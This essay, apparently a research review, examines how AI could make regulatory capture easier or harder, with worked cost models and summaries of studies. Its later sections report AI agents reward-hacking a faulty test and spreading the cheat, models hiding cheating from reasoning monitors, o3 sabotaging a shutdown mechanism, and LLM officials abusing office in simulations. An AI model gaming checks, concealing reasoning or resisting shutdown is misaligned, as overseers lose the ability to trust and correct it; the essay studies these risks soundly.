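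The advantage is smaller for tasks that still cost money. Clevinger said the California campaign succeeded partly because Klink had raised enough to run it properly. OneClickPolitics offers to recruit between 1,000 and 1,000,000 supporters for its clients. A small group can now write a good letter for almost nothing but still can't afford to reach half a million people. Nay thought campaign donations were arguably more influential than any text.

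Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club said in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that all comments will become less credible as agencies receive more AI-generated ones. If officials start to ignore emails, residents lose their main way of being heard, while companies can still send lobbyists to meetings.

### AI inside the agencies

Agencies also use AI to process public comments. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by subject and sentiment. The law requires agencies to give reasons for their rules, but Lee quotes a researcher who says it is generally impossible to understand how current AI systems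 reach their conclusions.

A further problem arises if the tool's supplier is subject to the rule. This is most likely in AI policy, because new AI rules would cover the companies that make the leading models. California already uses AI to gather public feedback on how AI affects jobs, according to Planning Magazine.

A company that supplies an agency with AI software for sorting public comments could benefit even without deliberately biasing the results. An agency that depends on the software has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and because the agency pays for the software, this influence costs the company nothing up front. The company's staff may also know better than anyone else how to word a comment so that the model sorts it favorably. If the software misses a serious objection, a court may strike down the rule, which would benefit a supplier that opposed regulation.

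An agency can check such a tool by having people read a random sample of the comments, much as engineering colleges rechecked the auditors' readings in Gujarat. If a tool sorts 20,000 comments and gets 5 percent of them wrong, a sample of 200 would almost certainly reveal some mistakes. But if the tool misses only one kind of technical objection, which appears in 20 of the comments, the sample has an 18 percent chance of including any of them. A second tool from a different supplier would help more with such rare errors.

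Software also makes false comments easier to find. A website called *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?* lets Southern Californians search for their names among the comments opposing the gas appliance rules. The agency could have emailed all 20,000 supposed senders instead of only the first 172. At the same reply rate, it would have received about 580 answers, enough to estimate, to within about 4 percentage points, the share who denied sending a comment, though people who reply may differ from those who don't. The agency is considering a secure comment portal and a system that would verify that each commenter is human.

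### Which side gets faster

AI could shorten both the time a firm needs to capture a regulator and the time the regulator needs to punish the firm. In the earlier model of a firm that violates first and buys protection later, the chance that capture comes first depends only on the ratio of these two times. If AI cuts both by the same proportion, that chance stays the same.

The firm's decision can still change. The table uses the earlier firm, which needs two years on average to capture a regulator that takes four years to punish. The firm gains $10,000 a year from violating, faces a $60,000 fine, and would be $11,400 better off after capture. AI cuts the time needed by the firm, the regulator or both by a quarter, and the value of capture stays the same.

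| Who gets faster | Chance that capture comes first | Expected gain from capture, per year of waiting | Expected loss per year of waiting | Does violating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 5.7 | 5 | Yes |
| The firm | 73% | 7.6 | 5 | Yes |
| The regulator | 60% | 5.7 | 10 | No |
| Both | 67% | 7.6 | 10 | No |

Equal progress in using AI deters this firm because fines arrive sooner while the yearly profit from violating stays at 10. A regulator therefore has to keep up with the firm, but it doesn't have to get ahead.

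In Southern California, the campaign took six months, but nine months after the vote the regulator still could not say how many of the emails were genuine. CiviClick might have been just as quick without AI. But the federal tools that Lee describes sort comments and do not detect violations, so they do not make punishment come sooner.

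## Whether organizations run by AI could capture regulators more completely

People directed the email campaign in Southern California, and AI was at most one of their tools. In an AI-run organization, AI systems would make the day-to-day decisions, including how to deal with regulators, and people would have only a formal or occasional role, such as signing the yearly accounts. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes OpenAI's five-stage scale of AI development. Systems at Stage 3 can act for a user for several days, and those at Stage 5 can do the work of an entire organization.

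As of late 2026, AI companies probably come closest to the last stage, since they use their newest systems for their own research and code. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, who said in March 2025 that AI might be writing essentially all code within a year. But a system that writes a company's code does not decide what the company sells or whether it obeys a rule. Hadfield and Koh also point out that an AI agent has no legal identity, so it cannot register or be sued, and any AI-run organization still needs a person or company behind it.

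Stix and colleagues expect AI companies to use their most advanced systems first, and sometimes only, internally, where outsiders could miss a build-up of economic and political power. This is conjecture, but regulators may already have some authority to examine internal use. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that the word "deploy" could cover internal use in most of them.

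### The investment formula with AI in charge

In the investment model, a firm pays 30 for influence that is worth 41.4 if it expects no look-back penalty. The table changes one term at a time. The amounts of the changes are invented, because nobody has measured how an AI-run organization would differ from a human-run one.

| Term | Change if AI makes the decisions | Value of capture | Basis for expecting the change |
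|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.4 | |
| Discount factor (d) | Rises from 0.95 to 0.99 | 55.0 | Conjecture |
| Influence outlay (K) | Falls from 30 to 10 | 41.4, at a lower price | Evidence for cheaper writing, conjecture for the rest |
| Upkeep (m) | Falls from 1 to 0.33 | 46.0 | The same |
| Reversal rate (h) | Falls from 0.1 to 0.05 | 61.5 | Conjecture |
| Look-back penalty (F) | A court can collect only 10 of a penalty of 40 | 34.8 instead of 15.2 | Legal argument |

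#### Patience

A human manager may leave the company before it benefits from capturing a regulator. Suppose the manager has a 10 percent chance of leaving each year and doesn't care what happens afterward. This lowers the manager's effective discount factor from 0.95 to 0.855. Capture is then worth 26 to the manager, who would not pay 30 for it. An AI system with no retirement or career to consider would value capture at the full 41.4 and pay the 30.

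Many human-run companies are already patient, however, because their owners can reward managers for long-term results. An AI system may not be patient. Its owner may have told it to maximize this quarter's profit, and Hadfield and Koh cite research that casts doubt on whether language models have stable preferences.

In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, a patient firm's unspoken job offers are believable because the firm protects its reputation. But a reputation needs reliable records. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Pei in which players can tamper with the records of their past conduct. In that model, cooperation always breaks down among players who stay in the game for a very long time, but sometimes survives among those who stay for a medium time. An official might therefore have less reason to trust an AI-run firm that could alter its records.

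Cooperation doesn't always require patience. In 2004 Tennenholtz showed that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even if they meet only once. If a firm and an agency both relied on such programs, they could make a secret bargain credible, which the firm in De Chiara and Schwarz's model could not do with a bribe. Current language models don't allow this, because reading the hundreds of billions of numbers that make up a model does not reveal what it will do.

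#### One policy across many agencies

AI has already made it easier to track proposed rules and write to officials. Hadfield and Koh suggest that it could also remove a limit on the size of firms. Large companies struggle to coordinate because people can share only so much information in a day and some of them shirk. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, so one organization could follow a single plan at dozens of agencies, offering a concession at one to win a favor at another.

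This could weaken the protection that comes from having several enforcers. In the earlier example, a firm would have paid 60 to capture two enforcers and gained only 21.7. If AI cut both the outlay and the upkeep by two-thirds, capturing both would cost 20 and be worth 27.5, so it would be profitable. Capturing three would cost 30 and be worth 19.5, so adding a third enforcer would still make capture unprofitable.

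Using the same plan everywhere is also risky, because exposing it at one agency may expose it at all of them. Suppose a firm has captured ten agencies, each enforcing a different rule, and each capture has a 10 percent chance of collapsing every year. If the collapses are independent, the ten captures are worth about 414 in total. If one collapse ends them all, each year the firm has a 65 percent chance of losing everything, and the captures are worth about 90. Hadfield and Koh raise a similar concern about copies of one AI agent all making the same mistake. They compare it with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a stock market fall that erased about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

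#### Fewer witnesses

Employees who know about a violation can report it. If 20 employees know, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, there is about an 18 percent chance that at least one does. If reporting is the only way for influence to collapse, capture is then worth 26.9 and the firm doesn't pay for it. If AI does the work and only two people know, the chance of a report drops to about 2 percent and capture is worth 87.1.

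This is the largest effect in these examples, but no data support it. Human employees often don't report what they know, as when the Boeing delegates kept quiet about faults they knew of. The calculation also assumes that no AI system would ever report a violation, but whether one would depends on how its developer trained it.

#### Nobody to imprison

A court cannot imprison an AI system, and it may not be able to punish the owner either. Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent. An owner who tells an AI agent to "go make $1 million" may not foresee that the agent will break a safety rule. But fines on companies, such as OSHA's, would still work.

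A look-back penalty deters a firm only if the firm will still have assets to seize. The firm in the example stops buying influence if it expects to lose more than about 17.4 after a reversal. If it can move its assets abroad or spend them until only 10 remain within reach, it still buys influence. Human-run companies can also hide assets, so AI might make this easier without being the cause.

Hadfield and Koh discuss two remedies. The law could require every AI agent to have a registered person or company that answers for its actions, or it could treat the agent as a legal person, like a corporation, provided the agent has assets that a court can seize. In the example, a deposit of 17.4 that the firm would forfeit after a reversal would be enough to deter it. Becker and Stigler's entry fee for officials works in much the same way.

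### States that depend on AI

An industry might also gain power over a government without trying to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work, governments would get most of their revenue from taxes on AI profits. The paper compares this with "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens. By the same reasoning, a regulator would hesitate to shut down the companies whose taxes fund the government.

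Human officials can also refuse an order, and soldiers and police can refuse to carry out a crackdown, but AI systems that replaced them might always obey. If AI also drafted and interpreted the law, citizens might need its help to understand a rule. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such a state could have less petty corruption and better public services, but they worry that people would lose the ability to correct it when it went wrong.

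This would not be capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires that the industry deliberately caused the change. Limits on lobbying would therefore do little for a government that had come to depend on AI revenue, but other sources of revenue might help.

The comparison with oil is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway is still a democracy after decades of large oil revenues, probably in part because it was one before it found oil. Citizens also keep their votes when they pay less tax. Kulveit and colleagues report that about 60 percent of US national income has gone to labor for over a century, so the dependence they fear is far from complete. They base their case on reasoning and historical analogy, not on measurement.

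### When brief capture does permanent damage

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks which developments could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The paper assumes that governments would restrain AI by limiting the computing power used to train models, moving large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, and checking on each other.

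Barnett lists 15 developments that could defeat this plan and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Barnett rates weak enforcement and the political influence of AI companies as reversible, and society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. Developing or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model is rated almost impossible to reverse, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. The best open models take up only about a terabyte, and a model that needs 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few.

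A regulator that recovers quickly may therefore still recover too late. Suppose a firm's influence over it has a 30 percent chance of collapsing each year. The influence is a poor investment for the firm, but it has a 49 percent chance of lasting two years. If a company needs two years without effective oversight to develop a dangerous model, it gets them about half the time. The investment formula leaves out this danger because it includes only the firm's gains, not the public's losses.

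Barnett bases the ratings on judgment and admits that no one knows where the points of no return lie. The paper's evidence that AI companies will use their influence to resist restraint is mainly their current lobbying, plus one case in which a company apparently paid for an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. More optimistically, Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies would probably enforce the limits. The proposed safeguards include whistleblower protection and permanent inspectors inside AI companies, like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

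### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a system meant to let regulation keep up with AI. Clark works for Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. A government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators that could show they achieve those results. Every company would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which one and could switch. The government would audit the regulators and could revoke their licenses.

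To address the danger that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, an expert group would license firms that test models by trying to misuse them. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to attract investment in better testing tools. They add that a government might have to watch only five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help companies cheat in order to win their business, and cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis and the FAA's oversight of Boeing as warnings. The experiment in Gujarat is a closer test. Plants there chose and paid their auditors, who left out most violations even though the state could take away their certification. Companies would also choose and pay their regulators in a regulatory market, so the system depends on the government rechecking results and actually revoking licenses.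 Hadfield and Clark concede that regulatory markets cannot make up for a lack of political will. These markets also need enough companies to support several regulators, and only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models.

How the government pays regulators also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulator that can test well, at a cost of 1, or test badly and find nothing. Companies see which it has chosen, and in the most interesting case they behave safely only if it tests well. If the government pays a bounty of 3 for catching unsafe conduct, a regulator that tests well still loses 1, because companies behave safely and it catches nobody. A regulator that tests badly also catches nobody but loses nothing, so regulators test badly and companies become unsafe.

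Now suppose the government pays the regulator 3 unless it finds that the regulator missed something. Testing well earns 2 and testing badly earns nothing, so regulators test well. This complicates Laffont and Tirole's advice to reward agencies for reporting proof, since a regulator that deters every violation has nothing to report. But the government needs its own experts to discover what the regulator missed. Bova and colleagues also leave out bribes. In this example, a company could defeat the scheme by offering the regulator more than 2 to test badly.

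In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes making such oversight voluntary. Developers that met the standards of a government-approved private body would be protected from lawsuits over harm done by customers who misuse their models. The proposal includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be the most lenient. If those safeguards failed, though, a developer would have both a friendly certifier and immunity from part of the look-back penalty, somewhat like the protection Congress gave gun companies in 2005.

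### How AI agents behave under rules

The best evidence on how groups of AI agents treat rules comes from programming. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Cheating included writing code that recognized the faulty test and returned the wrong answer it expected.

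Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone, but 94 percent cheated after seeing that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat. The agents had not agreed to cheat, and a message from the cheater recommending the trick made no difference. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the approval and penalized the cheater, 68 percent of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96 percent.

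If AI-run firms reacted to regulators this way, leniency toward one firm could spread violations through an industry, and a later crackdown would not fully stop them. Nobody would have planned the spread, so the evidence of intent that Carpenter and Moss require would be missing.

Other results from the same experiments point the other way. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six others, cheating reached 30 percent after three rounds when honest agents said nothing but only 12 percent when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and the tasks were all programming problems, with no fines or officials. Agents may have copied the cheat because it showed them a method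 that worked, not because they took its acceptance as permission.

No published simulation seems to let AI-run firms lobby, hire or pay their regulator, so there is no direct test of whether they would capture it. Some simulations do put AI agents under a regulator. In *Institutional AI* (2026), language models run competing firms in a simulated market, and a regulator penalizes signs that the firms are dividing the market among themselves. One firm, run by GPT-5 Mini, was losing all its profits to penalties and needed two clean rounds to get relief. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), a review of such work, cites Syrnikov and colleagues' finding that only strict enforcement curbed this kind of collusion. It adds that many of these markets have just two firms and fixed rules for how they interact. *Law in Silico* (2025) describes a simulated society with laws, courts and enforcement,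 which can be biased or opaque.

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) had AI agents play officials in simulated governments while another AI model looked for abuse of office. GPT-5 Mini broke the rules in 30 percent of runs when the system spread authority among institutions that oversaw each other, and in 75 and 87.5 percent under two other systems. They conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model. But the percentages imply only about ten runs for each combination of model and system, and the conclusion leaves out models that failed almost everywhere. One small model broke the rules in every run under every system.

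An AI company might also influence an honest regulator's decisions without contacting it. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, used 587,000 decisions by 13 language models to calculate what happens when a new model appears. In their example, Alice and Bob each choose a model to bargain for them, and a regulator picks the bargaining rules that divide the gains most equally. At first Alice gets 0.49 and Bob gets 0.50. Alice then releases a new model that would make the result less equal under the existing rules, so the regulator changes the rules. Nobody uses the new model under the new rules, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob gets 0.46.

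This happened in up to three in ten cases where a release helped one side and hurt the other. Letting the regulator ban one model made it more common. Shapira and colleagues stress that this is not evidence from a real market. Their regulator knows how every model would perform and changes its rules at once, while a real agency takes months or years to change a rule and would be harder to manipulate in this way.

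### Why AI might make capture harder

Regulators can use AI too. The firm in the earlier example, which violates first and buys protection later, gave up when AI sped up both sides equally. Vedanta and Kumaraguru cite a Brazilian government tool that flags suspicious public tenders and a Chinese program that looks for corruption in public bidding. Hadfield and Clark imagine a regulator that reads the data from every self-driving car and spots dangerous patterns before an accident. Cheap cameras and software could raise the trench firm's chance of detection far above 10 percent. Money and staff limit what regulators can do, and Hadfield and Clark see recruiting technical experts into government as a continuing problem.

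A regulator can also examine an AI system in ways it could never examine a manager, such as by presenting the same system with 1,000 simulated inspections and counting how often it lies. If the system would lie in 1 percent of such inspections, the test would almost certainly reveal it, unless the system recognized that it was being tested. The written record of its instructions and messages could show intent better than most investigations of people do.

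These records can mislead, though. Vaid cites experiments by Baker and colleagues in which developers penalized models whenever their written reasoning revealed cheating. Under strong training pressure, the models went on cheating but stopped writing about it. Inspecting an AI's reasoning therefore works best if nobody trains the AI to pass the inspection. Embedded evaluators like those at Anthropic and OpenAI could check for such training, but only while the companies let them in.

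A regulator that finds a fault in an AI system could order the developer to retrain it, which would correct every copy, whereas replacing a dishonest manager changes only one person. The regulator could also have the system switched off, which would end its influence at once. But Hadfield and Koh mention a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down, and a company or AI system that had kept a copy of the model could restart it elsewhere.

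Even with AI, elections and legislatures move at a human pace. An AI system could draft a bill in minutes, but it would have to wait for hearings and votes, which would give opponents time to read it. The opioid industry needed two years to get its 2016 law through Congress. This slowness makes capture through legislation harder, but it also protects the industry's law once it has passed.

### Where a firm still needs people

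Some forms of influence depend on human allies however capable the AI is.

| Form of influence | People the firm needs |
|---|---|
| A job for a former regulator | An official who wants the job, and a workplace that plausibly needs them |
| A law that removes a power or blocks state rules | Majorities in both chambers, and usually the president |
| A smaller enforcement budget | Legislators |
| Contributions through a political action committee | Managers or employees who donate |
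| Public comments on a rule | Officials who read them, and residents if the comments are to look like public opinion |
| Certifying its own compliance | Possibly nobody |

An AI-run firm would be at a disadvantage in several methods of capture. It would have few jobs to offer, so hiring an inspector who had been lenient would look much more like a bribe. It would also have few managers to fund a political action committee, though it could still pay lobbyists. Officials might distrust an offer from a machine, especially one that could record everything they said. But the firm's owners could make the offer themselves, so distrust would matter most where no person spoke for the firm.

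Self-certification needs the fewest people, and AI could make the most difference there. Suppose a firm's AI prepares the safety certificate and the agency's software approves it. If the software has a blind spot that favors the firm, the firm can benefit for years without persuading or paying anyone, and no official has a reason to feel guilty or confess. The agency could reduce this risk by having its own staff recheck a random sample of approvals, so that people the firm did not choose would again review some of its certificates.
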